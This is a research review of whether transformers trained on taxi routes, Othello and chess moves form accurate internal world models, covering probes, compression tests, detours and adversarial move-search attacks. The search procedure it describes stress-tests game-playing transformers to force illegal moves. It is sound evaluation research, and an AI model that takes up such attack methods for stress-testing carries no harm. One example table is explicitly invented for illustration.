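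Vafa and colleagues found that the random-walk model's compression score also depended on suffix length, falling from 100% with single-turn suffixes to 50% with full-length ones. The model's probe accuracy of 0.99 did not predict this failure either. A probe can recover the intersection even when the model's activations also differ between routes to it, and those differences may affect its later predictions.

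The team reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, using an algorithm that starts from the real intersections and adds a false street only when a route requires one. The random-walk model's map includes streets that run in physically impossible directions and pass over other streets. The team then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. So occasional slips with a correct map alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

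For these maps, the team chose origins and destinations at random, so the journeys differed from those in training, and only 65% to 80% of the models' routes were valid. But the maps were similarly incoherent when the team used the training distribution, where more than 95% of routes were valid.

### Detours

If a model tracks its location correctly, a forced turn should do little harm, because the model can plan again from the new intersection. Vafa and colleagues tested this by giving each of the model's turns a fixed probability of being replaced with another legal one. The replacement was either any legal turn, chosen at random (a random detour), or the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability (an adversarial detour). The destination always remained reachable.

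The shortest-route model completed 99% of journeys validly without detours, 69% with random detours at 1% of turns, and 8% with random detours at 10% of turns. For the model trained on routes with delays, the rates were 96%, 52% and 3%. The random-walk model stayed at 99% or above with detours at up to 10% of turns. With detours at 75% of turns, it completed 74% of journeys when the detours were random and 51% when they were adversarial.

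At the 1% detour rate, only about a third of journeys include even one detour, because the shortest-route training sequences contain about 38 directions on average. Roughly as many journeys failed as had a detour, which suggests that the model seldom recovered from a single unexpected turn. This is a rough estimate, since the success rate has a standard error of five percentage points.

Adversarial detours were hardly worse than random ones for the two shortest-route models, because almost any departure from their training routes made them fail. The difference was larger for the random-walk model, which was trained on a much wider range of routes. Adversarial detours are also a fairly weak attack, because they lead the model to unfamiliar places whether or not it is likely to fail there. Balogh and Jelasity later included them among several attacks on chess models.

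### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also ran the tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues had released.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network passes this test, but the championship network almost never treats two move orders that reach the same board alike. The networks also differed in the detour tests, in which researchers replace some of a network's moves with other legal ones as it generates a whole game. With no replacements, every game from both networks was legal. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves at random, 97% of the synthetic network's games stayed legal, but only 5% of the championship network's did.

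A test on a model's own games can be easy to pass. The championship network scored perfectly on such a test without detours, but Li and colleagues found that its top choice was illegal about 5% of the time on championship games held out of training. When the network plays both sides, it can stay within familiar sequences of moves and avoid the positions in which it fails.

The synthetic network's success on the compression and distinction tests is good evidence that its board is mostly correct, but a network can pass both and still be unsound, because these tests would not reveal a rare fault. The researchers found pairs of move orders by simulating 1,000 random games and looking for boards that at least two of them reached. Random games diverge quickly, so nearly all such boards must come from the opening. Garg's 34 illegal moves in 1,000 random games mean that at most 3.4% of games contained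 one. That is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding that between 96% and 99% of the network's games stayed legal under detours.

### How much depends on the threshold

The compression and distinction scores depend on the threshold ε. Balogh and Jelasity object that this threshold is ad hoc. They prefer to search directly for violations of soundness, a method that does not require defining which moves the model "accepts".

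The objection matters most for models trained on skilled play. Strong players hardly ever make certain legal moves, so a model trained on their games should give those moves a very low probability. Balogh and Jelasity point out that training on the next move does not let a model separate illegal moves from bad ones. Two move orders may also lead to the same board but give different information about the players, and so about what they will do next. A model with a perfect board could then fail the compression test. This could account for some of the championship network's score of zero, but it can't explain the detour result, which depends only on whether the network's top choice is legal.

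Vafa and colleagues checked the taxi models with thresholds from 0.1 down to one in a million. They also tried accepting the k most likely turns, or the smallest set of turns whose total probability exceeds some value p. They conclude that no model recovers the map under any of these rules. This is convincing for the two shortest-route models, whose distinction precision never exceeds 0.48 and whose recall never exceeds 0.34.

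The random-walk model is more sensitive:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.0001, the model does fairly well on all three measures. Its map is still flawed, but the claim that it fails for half of all states depends on the threshold. The team ran these checks only on the taxi models, so there is no corresponding evidence for Othello.

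Compression also has the opposite weakness to average accuracy, because it can make a nearly correct model look very bad. Thirty suffixes of 40 moves involve 1,200 comparisons with the threshold. If the model passed each one independently with probability 0.999, it would pass all of them only about 30% of the time. A single move with a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after the other is enough to fail the pair.

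*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives another reason to interpret compression scores carefully. It reports a test in which the two routes to an intersection stay fixed while the destination moves farther away, which lengthens the suffixes. Across seven ranges of distance, compression scores fell as the model's rate of illegal moves rose, with a correlation of −0.957. Distance should make little difference if compression measures only whether the model treats the two routes as equivalent. The paper attributes both the lower scores and the illegal moves to the model losing track of its location on long and unusual journeys. A low score may therefore reflect errors that occur during the suffix rather than two different internal states at its start. The model's tracking is faulty under either explanation, and it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides with adversarial detours.

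Some of the failure may come from the network's shape. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 narrow layers on the taxi data, while the smaller of Vafa and colleagues' models had 12 wide layers and about the same number of parameters. Adding depth improved performance substantially, but adding width hardly helped. This fits the earlier point that depth limits how many updates a transformer can chain.

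### Boards that allow the same moves

A low score on these measures shows that a model's state differs from the true one, but not what the model uses instead. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested one candidate for Othello, the set of legal next moves. A network that used this proxy state would treat the boards after C5 and D6 as the same, because both allow the same next moves.

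Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, measures how a network generalises when researchers train it further on a small new task. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read anything from the activations. Researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, so all move orders leading to the same board share a label. They train the network on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other sequences, then repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, its predictions for two sequences should always match when they reach the same board and match only by chance when they reach different boards.

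Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after sequence x, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label that the network predicts after training on dataset D. The score for distinguishing different boards is

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j)) \mid \phi(x_i)\neq\phi(x_j)\big]$$

which the researchers rescale so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A matching score, R-IB, measures how consistently the network gives the same prediction for the same board.

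To test the proxy, they split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. A lower score means the network's predictions for the two boards were more alike.

| Network | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

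The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent networks, and the two Mamba networks are newer models that also carry a state from step to step. In all five networks, predictions were more alike for boards with the same legal moves, and the paper reports that every difference is statistically significant.

This is the most direct evidence that Othello models tend to use a specific proxy, the set of legal moves, in place of the full board. However, they don't seem to do so completely. If the networks used only the set of legal moves, the scores in the first column should be close to zero. They are around 0.5, so the networks still distinguish many boards that allow the same moves.

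The gap also has other possible explanations. Boards with the same legal moves tend to be alike in other respects. The boards after C5 and D6 differ in only two squares, and the same player is to move. A network that responded to the general resemblance between boards, or just to the move number, could produce a similar gap. The sample makes this harder to rule out because its 210 ten-move openings are all reorderings of one another that end on the same board. The researchers chose these openings because two sequences in a random sample would almost never reach the same board unless they contained the same moves, so a network could score well by checking for reordered moves. But this choice limits the result to a small part of the opening.

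A transformer with random initial weights, trained only on the small labelling task, scored 0.708 on R-IB and 0.843 on D-IB. The transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 and 0.624, so having learned Othello did not help on this test. Because the paper gives no untrained comparison for the split by legal moves, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from learning to predict moves.

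Other tasks in the same paper show that the trained transformer had learned more about the board than which moves are legal. When the researchers trained it further to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer. The legal moves alone would give only a rough answer.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the true one. They interpret this to mean that a network recovers "enough of" the board to work out the next move. This is plausible, but many discs don't affect the next move, so even random errors would often leave the legal moves unchanged.

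### Why squares that don't matter yet are less reliable

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation based on training. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and compared how well linear probes could read the squares that affect which moves are legal next and the squares that do not. The probes did better on the squares that affect the next legal moves at every layer, and the gap grew in later layers.

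They then asked why the network learns the other squares, since it can predict the next move without them. They identify two indirect sources of training signal besides the direct one from the next prediction. In *pre-caching*, attention heads at later moves can use information computed at the current move, so errors in later predictions also adjust the weights that compute it. In *circuit sharing*, the network applies the same weights at every move, so a computation learned because D5 matters in one position also runs in positions where D5 does not matter.

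To measure these effects, they retrained the network from the same starting point on the same data and split each weight update among the three sources. They then estimated how far each source moved the network towards its final representation of each square. The direct signal had a clearly positive influence for squares that affected the next move. For the other squares, its influence was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing still had a positive influence.

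The network represents more than the set of legal moves, as its success at counting discs also suggests, but training does less to correct its errors on squares that don't affect the next prediction. A wrong disc there can still cause an illegal move later, if play reaches a position where that disc determines whether a line is flanked.

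## Searching for move sequences that make a model fail

Random games are a slow way to find a fault that appears only after particular moves, but an opponent can search for those moves. Balogh and Jelasity presented such a search procedure at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and applied it to transformers trained on lists of chess moves. The opponent, or *adversary*, makes only legal moves and chooses them to draw an invalid reply from the model. Any invalid reply proves that the model is not sound.

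### The search procedure

A game against the adversary runs as follows:

1. Start from a short fixed opening, the *warm-up sequence*. Call the moves so far s.
2. Give each of the adversary's legal moves a score f.
3. Play the move with the highest score.
4. Let the model reply. If the reply is invalid, the adversary wins.
5. Otherwise, add the reply to s and go back to step 2, until the game ends.

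If W(s) is the set of legal moves after s, and sa is the sequence s followed by the move a, the adversary plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\in W(s)} f(s,a)$$

The attacks differ only in f. Let M(b | s) be the probability that the model gives to move b after s. The *illegal-move oracle* looks one reply ahead and scores each candidate by the probability of the model's likeliest illegal reply:

$$f_{\text{IMO}}(s,a)=\max_{b\notin W(sa)} M(b\mid sa)$$

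The *board-state oracle* uses a probe instead. It scores a candidate by the probe's loss, a measure of how far the decoded board is from the true board after that move:

$$f_{\text{BSO}}(s,a)=\mathcal{L}_B(M,sa)$$

If the model derives its moves from the board that the probe decodes, it should also make illegal moves when that decoded board is badly wrong.

*Adversarial detours*, which Balogh and Jelasity adapted from Vafa and colleagues, play the legal move that the model considers least likely:

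$$f_{\text{AD}}(s,a)=-M(a\mid s)$$

Balogh and Jelasity compared these attacks with two baselines. One plays random legal moves, and the other plays the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability, so f is M(a | s). In the second baseline, the model in effect plays both sides, except that the adversary's moves are restricted to legal ones.

### One step by hand

Suppose a model playing Black in Othello has opened with C5. The adversary, as White, can reply C4, C6 or E6. All the numbers in this table are invented:

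| White's candidate | Model's probability for it | Probe loss after it | Likeliest legal reply | Likeliest illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.36 | 0.09 | D3 (0.24) | F4 (0.03) |
| C6 | 0.34 | 0.06 | E3 (0.24) | B6 (0.27) |
| E6 | 0.30 | 0.04 | F5 (0.22) | E7 (0.05) |

The illegal-move oracle compares the scores 0.03, 0.27 and 0.05 and plays C6. The model's top choice is then B6, which is illegal because it flanks no discs, so the adversary wins immediately. B6 would have been legal if Black had opened with D6, so the model in this invented example partly confuses the boards after C5 and D6. Only the reply C6 exposes this confusion on the next move.

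The other attacks miss this failure because they do not play C6. The board-state oracle plays C4, which has the highest probe loss, and adversarial detours play E6, which has the lowest probability. The baseline that follows the model's predictions also plays C4. In each case the model replies with a legal move and the game continues. A random player would choose C6 one time in three.

The oracle's score can fail to predict even whether the model's next reply will be legal. If the model had given E3 a probability of 0.30, it would have played E3 and survived, although C6 would still have had the highest score. The oracle can also miss an immediate win. Suppose that after another candidate move, the model's most probable illegal reply had a probability of 0.20 and its most probable legal reply 0.15. That candidate would make the model fail, but the oracle would choose one that scored 0.27,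 even if the model then had a legal reply at 0.30. If the model always plays its most probable move, scoring each candidate by the highest illegal probability minus the highest legal probability would avoid this mistake.

The search also plans at most one reply ahead, so it can miss a harmless-looking move that sets up a failure three turns later. So even a thousand games without a win would not prove that a model is sound.

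### The same search on Othello-GPT

There appears to be no published attack of this kind on Othello-GPT. The closest is the detour test by Vafa and colleagues, which did not involve looking ahead for moves that would lead the model to reply illegally.

The search would take little compute. Each Othello move is a single token, so running the network once on a candidate sequence gives a probability for every square. The adversary needs one run per candidate, and the run for the move it plays also gives the network's reply.

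*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) notes that Othello starts with four legal moves and that the number generally rises before falling as the board fills. If there are ten on average, and the adversary has about 25 turns after a ten-move warm-up, one run per legal move comes to about 250 runs of the network per game, or 250,000 for 1,000 games. Adversarial detours need only about 50 runs per game, because each turn takes one run to score all the candidates and another to get the reply.

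The search takes more computation in chess because a move consists of two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination, plus a third if a pawn promotes. After each candidate move, the first run gives only the probabilities of the starting squares. The adversary then has to run the model again for each starting square it examines.

Checking every sequence is practical only near the start of the game. Othello has 4 possible sequences of one move, 12 of two moves and 56 of three, and the number keeps multiplying.

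The program would also have to handle passes. If a candidate leaves the network's side without a legal move, the next token should be another move by the adversary's side, so the program has to check the prediction against the adversary's legal moves. Passes may be a good target, since the synthetic network fails more often after one.

The network trained on championship games would probably be easy to beat. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* tested it on random legal move sequences. After 15 moves, the network chose a legal 16th move 88% of the time, and its accuracy fell further as the sequences grew longer. Even if its accuracy stayed at 88% and its errors were independent, it would make ten legal replies in a row only about 28% of the time.

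The synthetic network is harder to attack. At the error rate Garg measured in random games, a random opponent would see an illegal reply in about 1.4% of games in which the network makes 25 replies. Nobody has measured how much the illegal-move oracle would raise that figure. An attack would also produce a collection of positions in which the network fails, which the 2024 group would have needed to test its conjecture about unusual positions.

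### Twenty-four chess models

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. Each model uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, and has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contain games played by humans or chess engines (500,000, 8 million and 16 million).

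The basic training method, also used for Othello-GPT, is to predict the next token. A second method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two methods are the same as these, but with a board probe trained together with the model.

In the main experiments, the models always play their top choice, so the opening determines the whole game against any attack except random moves. To get 1,000 games per attack, Balogh and Jelasity therefore took 1,000 different ten-move openings from each model's training data. The adversary always plays White. White's move and Black's reply count as two moves here.

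A model's average rate of legal moves can be a misleading guide to how it performs against an adversary. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time on unseen test games, but it failed in 97.2% of games against the illegal-move oracle. Those games lasted about 52 moves after the warm-up, counting both sides. If the model made independent errors at its average rate, even 50 replies would include an illegal move only about 7% of the time.

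The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of games in which this model failed. It also covers experiments in which the model draws each token at random, either from its four most likely tokens or from the smallest set with a total probability of 90%. The last column gives the time per game on one H100 graphics processor, measured with sampling from the four most likely tokens.

| Attack | Top choice | Four likeliest tokens | Likeliest 90% | Seconds per game |
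|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 28.7 |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 70.3% | 80.4% | 0.9 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | 70.6% | 78.4% | 15.9 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 1.5 |
| Model's preferred moves | 17.2% | 31.5% | 40.8% | 0.9 |

The illegal-move oracle was the strongest attack on every model that played its top-choice move. Its success rate was at least 97.2% on each of the 12 models trained on random games. Models trained by next-token prediction on the largest sets of skilled games resisted it much better, at least from familiar openings. A thousand games at 28.7 seconds each take about eight hours, so the attack is slower than random play, but a small research group could easily run it.

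The model also fails without an opponent. When Balogh and Jelasity let it play both sides after the warm-up, with no corrections, 26.3% of games ended in a failure. The baseline that follows the model's preferences had a lower rate, 17.2%, because it corrects White's errors and only Black's errors count as failures.

Another 24 models with the architecture of LLaMA, a later family of language models, gave similar results. The illegal-move oracle beat the model trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games 97.9% of the time. In *chess-models* (2026), Balogh and Jelasity released all 48 models and 24 board probes, so other researchers can repeat the attacks or try new ones.

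### Models that sample their moves

Balogh and Jelasity say that the attacks keep roughly the same relative strength when the models sample their moves, but adversarial detours are a large exception for the model in the table. Their success rate rises from 51.6% to 94.4% with sampling, almost as high as the oracle's, and they need only about a twentieth of the computation. A likely reason is that, in unfamiliar positions, the model gives illegal moves some probability but ranks none of them first. If it samples, it will then eventually play an illegal move that it would have avoided by always playing its top choice.

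This also weakens one of their conclusions. The oracle's score is designed for a model that plays its top choice, but the oracle still wins nearly every game against a model that samples its moves. They infer that it finds whole regions of positions where the model's knowledge has gaps, rather than one-off errors. That may be right, but a long game gives a sampling model many chances to draw an unlikely illegal move, so a high success rate is weaker evidence of such gaps than it is for a model that plays its top choice.

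Another version of the oracle adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking the largest. Against the model in the table, this raised the success rate from 97.2% to 99.4% for top-choice play and from 95.8% to 97.9% for four-token sampling. Against the model trained on the same games to spread its probability over the legal options, the success rate for top-choice play fell from 99.2% to 96.7%.

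Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the attack and the model are mismatched, because the attack ranks whole moves while the model generates them one token at a time. Suppose a model gives one starting square a probability of 0.4, divided equally among four destinations, and another square 0.35 with a single destination. The most likely whole move starts from the second square, with a probability of 0.35, while each of the other moves has 0.10. But the model selects the first square, because it generates the starting square before the destination.

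### Illegal moves and false endings

An attack can succeed without producing an illegal move. The chess models have a token that marks the end of a game, and predicting it while legal moves remain also counts as a failure. Balogh and Jelasity report illegal moves and false endings separately. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the figures are as follows, with the last two columns giving the share of successes in neither category and the average length of a game after the warm-up:

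| Attack | All successes | Illegal move | False ending | Neither | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 51.5 |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 96.7 |
| Model's preferred moves | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 46.7 |

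More than half of the oracle's wins are therefore false endings. Still, 44.5% of games end in an illegal move, far more than expected from the model's average accuracy. Against random moves, the model replies illegally in 9.3% of games, close to the rate expected from a 0.14% error rate over games of that length. Against the oracle, it does so nearly five times as often, in games half as long.

Balogh and Jelasity state that illegal moves account for the vast majority of successful attacks in almost all cases. They list the oracle's result against this model as an exception, but false endings outnumber illegal moves in four of the five attacks on the model.

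Every random game in the training data ends under the rules, by checkmate, by stalemate (the player to move has no legal move but is not in check), by repetition of a position, or because too few pieces remain to force a win. A model that predicts the end too early may have a wrong internal board, or it may have the right board and miscalculate whether the king can escape. It may also have lost information about earlier positions, which matter for repetition but do not appear on the board. Even without an adversary, this model put the end marker after the last move and nowhere else in only 68% of 11,000 games that ended in checkmate or stalemate.

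Human games raise another problem because many stop early, when a player resigns or both agree to a draw. In the set of 16 million human games, 70% end this way. A model that has learned to predict the end of the game after a serious mistake is imitating its data correctly, but it breaks the rules as Balogh and Jelasity define them. The next-token model trained on those games failed in 28.7% of games against the baseline that chooses moves using the model's own predictions. False endings accounted for 21.2 percentage points of that, and illegal moves for 3.0.

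Separating the failures also changes the ranking of the attacks and shows that steering towards unlikely moves does expose errors. Adversarial detours, which do this, force an illegal move in 25.6% of games, compared with 9.3% for random moves. For the next-token model trained on 2 million random games, the figures are 61.1% and 29.8%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that detours do about as well as random moves, perhaps because the model treats all unlikely moves much the same. Random moves are even slightly ahead in the table's totals, but that is because they gain so many successes of some other kind.

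### Collapse after move 150

Balogh and Jelasity do not explain why the two categories add up to less than the total. The most likely explanation is game length. They removed games longer than 150 moves from the training data, and they report that many models suddenly become extremely unreliable beyond that point. If the breakdown leaves out most failures after move 150, the missing share should be largest for the attacks that produce the longest games.

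In the table, the missing share is larger for the longer attacks. It is 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points for the three attacks that average 44 to 52 moves, 22.3 points for detours, which average 97 moves, and 41.6 points for random moves, which average 107.

The model trained on the same 10 million games to spread its probability over the legal moves also fits the pattern. It lost 87.4% of its games against random moves, but illegal moves and false endings account for only 11.8 percentage points of that. Its games against random moves averaged 131 moves after the ten-move warm-up, so a typical game came close to the limit or passed it.

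This is an inference from the published averages, and some of the missing failures could have another source. For instance, replies that do not form a move might belong to neither category. But these replies alone would explain why the missing share grows so steadily with length only if they too occur mainly after move 150.

The collapse therefore accounts for most of the 67.3% success rate of random moves, but little of the oracle's 97.2%. Without the unexplained share, random moves would have succeeded in 25.7% of games.

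Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models lack an abstract board representation that works for games of any length. The collapse is weak evidence for this, because GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence, and training on games of up to 150 moves leaves the vectors for later places untrained. Those vectors could disrupt the computation of a board that had been correct until then. Some of the LLaMA models can still predict legal moves after move 150, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect this is because LLaMA models encode position in the sequence differently. Even so, the behaviour of the LLaMA models also changes noticeably around move 150.

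A failure at move 151 does refute soundness, but it reveals little about whether the model's board was right at move 100.

Othello-GPT would avoid both complications. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, and *From States to Dynamics* gives the network's context length as 59 tokens, which is enough to predict the last move of a full game. The network's vocabulary also has no end marker, so an adversary could win only by getting the network to make an illegal move at a game length seen in training.

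### Which errors show a wrong board

Balogh and Jelasity sort the chess models' failures into seven types and discuss which of them reveal a wrong board:

| Error type | What the model does | Clear evidence of a wrong board? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent piece | Moves from an empty square | Yes |
| Opponent's piece | Moves a piece that belongs to the other side | Yes |
| Immovable piece | Picks one of its own pieces that has no legal move | No |
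| Invalid direction | Moves a piece the wrong way, such as a rook diagonally | No |
| Erroneous move | Breaks another rule, for example by jumping over a piece or castling when it may not | No |
| Structural error | Produces tokens that do not form a move, such as "e8q" | No |
| Incorrect end prediction | Announces the end of a game that is still going | No |

In their view, only the errors in the first two rows clearly come from a wrong internal board. Immovable pieces, invalid directions, erroneous moves and false endings can also come from a poor grasp of the rules or a faulty record of the game's history.

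Suppose the model, playing Black, has its king on e8 and a knight on e7, while White has a rook on e1 and the squares between the rook and the knight are empty. The knight cannot move, because that would expose the king to the rook. If the model moves it anyway, its internal board may be missing the rook or have it on the wrong square, or the board may be correct and the model may have failed to check whether the king would be safe. A model can also castle illegally with every piece in the right place, if its internal state doesn't record that the king moved earlier and came back.

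Immovable pieces and erroneous moves were always among the most common errors. The illegal-move oracle produced a larger share of errors that involve applying the rules (immovable pieces, invalid directions and erroneous moves) than the other attacks did. So the share of games that clearly reveal a misplaced or missing piece must be lower than the 44.5% in which the oracle forced an illegal move from the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. The search stops at the first failure it finds, whatever its type, so a rare type of error may just be harder to trigger than the others.

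Within these three types, models trained on random games failed overwhelmingly on king moves. A king may not move to a square that any enemy piece attacks, so checking a king move can require information from all over the board. One misplaced bishop far away can make a forbidden square look safe. But king moves are also the hardest to check with a perfect board, so these errors could come from either an inaccurate internal board or a mistake in checking the move. The models trained by next-token prediction on the large sets of skilled games struggled mostly with pawn moves.

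Othello's simpler rules would make the failures an adversary finds easier to classify. *From States to Dynamics* divides illegal moves into three classes: moves to occupied squares, moves to empty squares that flank nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. A move to an occupied square suggests that the network is tracking the filled squares incorrectly. A move that only the opponent could make suggests that it has swapped "mine" and "yours", as could happen after a pass. A move that flanks nothing is harder to diagnose, because either one wrong disc on the internal board or a misapplied flanking rule could produce it.

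Even the clearest chess errors are evidence of a wrong internal board only if the model uses that board to choose its moves. A model could correctly represent e4 as empty and still start a move from there if it chose the starting square by a shortcut that bypassed the board. The board-state oracle's poor results are one reason to take that possibility seriously.

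## Whether the fault lies in the internal board or in its use

In the earlier chess example, a model playing Black moves a knight and illegally exposes its king on e8 to a white rook on e1. There are three possible explanations:

- *Wrong board*: the rook is missing from the model's internal board or stands on another square, and the knight move would be legal on that board.
- *Misapplied rule*: the internal board is right and the model derives its moves from it, but it fails to check whether the king is safe.
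- *Unused board*: a probe can decode the right board, but the model chose the knight by some shortcut that does not depend on it.

The explanations make different predictions about probes, interventions and adversarial games:

| | Wrong board | Misapplied rule | Unused board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded board when the model fails | Has an error that would make the illegal move legal | Right | Often right, and any errors don't match the model's |
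| Editing the internal board | Putting the rook back on e1 stops the knight move | Deleting the knight stops the model from moving it, but the model still exposes its king in similar positions | The model tries to move the knight even after the edit deletes it |
| An adversary that makes the board less accurate | Causes more illegal moves | Causes more illegal moves, but many failures also occur with an accurate board | Causes no more illegal moves than other unfamiliar positions do |

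A model can also combine them, for example by using its board in most positions and a shortcut in the rest.

*Unused board* is a plausible explanation, even though a network gains little by computing something it ignores. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clear case of this in very small networks that read nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply nested the current position was, yet removing that information barely affected the networks' performance. Their performance collapsed when the researchers blocked the one attention link that identified the last unclosed bracket.

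### Attacking the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity argue that most of their chess models do not use their internal board. Part of their evidence comes from the board-state oracle, the attack that plays whichever move makes the probe's output most wrong. Against the next-token model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in only about 6% of games, while random moves succeeded in 10.7%. The attack did make the probe less accurate than it was in ordinary games. If the models relied on the decoded board, they should have failed more often.

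However, these success rates include false endings and failures after move 150, which may have nothing to do with the board. The comparison looks different for illegal moves alone. The following table gives the share of games in which each attack forced an illegal move from the next-token models trained on random games:

| Training games | Board-state oracle | Model's preferred moves | Random moves | Adversarial detours |
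|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 70.0% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 80.3% |
| 2 million | 38.5% | 18.8% | 29.8% | 61.1% |
| 10 million | 13.4% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 25.6% |

The board-state oracle forced at least twice as many illegal moves as the preferred-moves baseline, in games of about the same length or shorter. It also forced more than random moves did, even though the games against random moves were much longer.

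This does not show that the models use the board. Adversarial detours, which do not use the probe, forced even more illegal moves. Those games were longer, however, so unfamiliar positions could have made both the probe and the model less accurate. The oracle also had no clear advantage over the preferred-moves baseline on models trained to spread their probability over the legal options. The attack therefore fits either view, and the low overall success rates make the case for an unused board look stronger than it is.

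### How accurate the decoded board is

The chess probes assign each square one of 13 labels, twelve for the pieces (six types in each colour) and one for an empty square. On the next-token model trained on human games, the probe labelled 97.0% of all squares correctly, but only 91.8% of those that held a piece or that it labelled as holding one.

This smaller group contains all of the probe's errors because it includes any empty square that the probe labels as occupied. An error rate of 3.0% over 64 squares is about 1.9 errors per board. If those errors make up 8.2% of the group, it contains about 24 squares. The other 40 are empty squares that the probe labelled correctly, and including them lowers the overall error rate.

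The problem gets worse as players capture pieces. When six pieces remain, a probe that labels every square empty is right on 58 of 64 squares, or 91%. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes became less accurate on pieces later in the game while their overall accuracy stayed high. Giving occupied squares up to 20 times as much weight in training improved accuracy on pieces slightly but made no difference to the board-state oracle.

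Training the probe together with the model greatly improved the decoded board. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, accuracy rounded to 100% both overall and on pieces. The illegal-move oracle still beat this model in 97.6% of games, almost the same rate as without the joint probe.

This may not rule out a wrong board, because the accuracy figure comes from ordinary test games and the oracle steers towards unusual positions. The probe also reads only the 64 squares, while the legality of a move can depend on other parts of the true state. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing chess positions from move lists, scores the squares separately from these other parts. Its main transformer got all 64 squares right in 81.25% of positions, and the player to move, castling rights and *en passant* information (whether a special pawn capture is available on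 the next move) right in 97.53%.

### Whether the illegal moves fit the decoded board

If a wrong internal board causes an illegal move, the move should usually be legal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity checked this for the illegal moves that the board-state oracle forced, but their definitions of the resulting ratio conflict. The table caption defines it as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, while the main text defines it as the share that are illegal there.

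Only the caption's definition fits the numbers. For the next-token models with joint probes trained on the three largest datasets, the ratio is between 2.3% and 5.1%. These probes are almost perfect on ordinary games, so their boards should forbid nearly every illegal move. Under the main text's definition, the boards would allow about 95% to 98% of the illegal moves. The ratio would also contradict Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the probe agrees with the true board better than the model's output does.

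Under the caption's definition, 14.4% of the illegal moves by the next-token model trained on 10 million random games would be legal on the decoded board. Most of the others must have another cause, unless the probe decodes the internal board incorrectly.

For models trained on 500,000 games, the ratio is much higher, at 25.8% to 57.5%. A wrong board could account for many of those illegal moves. But some of these decoded boards have about ten wrong squares, enough to make many illegal moves legal by chance. A fair test would also measure how often illegal moves that the model did not choose are legal on the same decoded boards. Balogh and Jelasity do not report this.

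They also do not state whether the ratio counts false endings as illegal moves. This matters because the board-state oracle succeeded in 54.1% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games but forced an illegal move in only 13.4%. If the 14.4% ratio covers all successes, moves that fit the decoded board occurred in about 7.8% of games. That would be 58% of the games with an illegal move, assuming hardly any false endings fit the decoded board. The evidence would then favour the explanation that this model's internal board is wrong.

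### Agreement among the model, the probe and the rules

Balogh and Jelasity also compared three sets of moves after each sequence s: the legal moves W(s), the moves that would be legal on the decoded board, W_B(s), and the moves to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.01, W_M(s). They measured how well two sets agree by their intersection over union, the number of moves in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

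$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no moves in common. In Othello, after Black opens with C5, the legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. On the board without flips, they would be C4, E6, B5, D3 and F5. Two of the six distinct moves are in both sets, so the score is 0.33.

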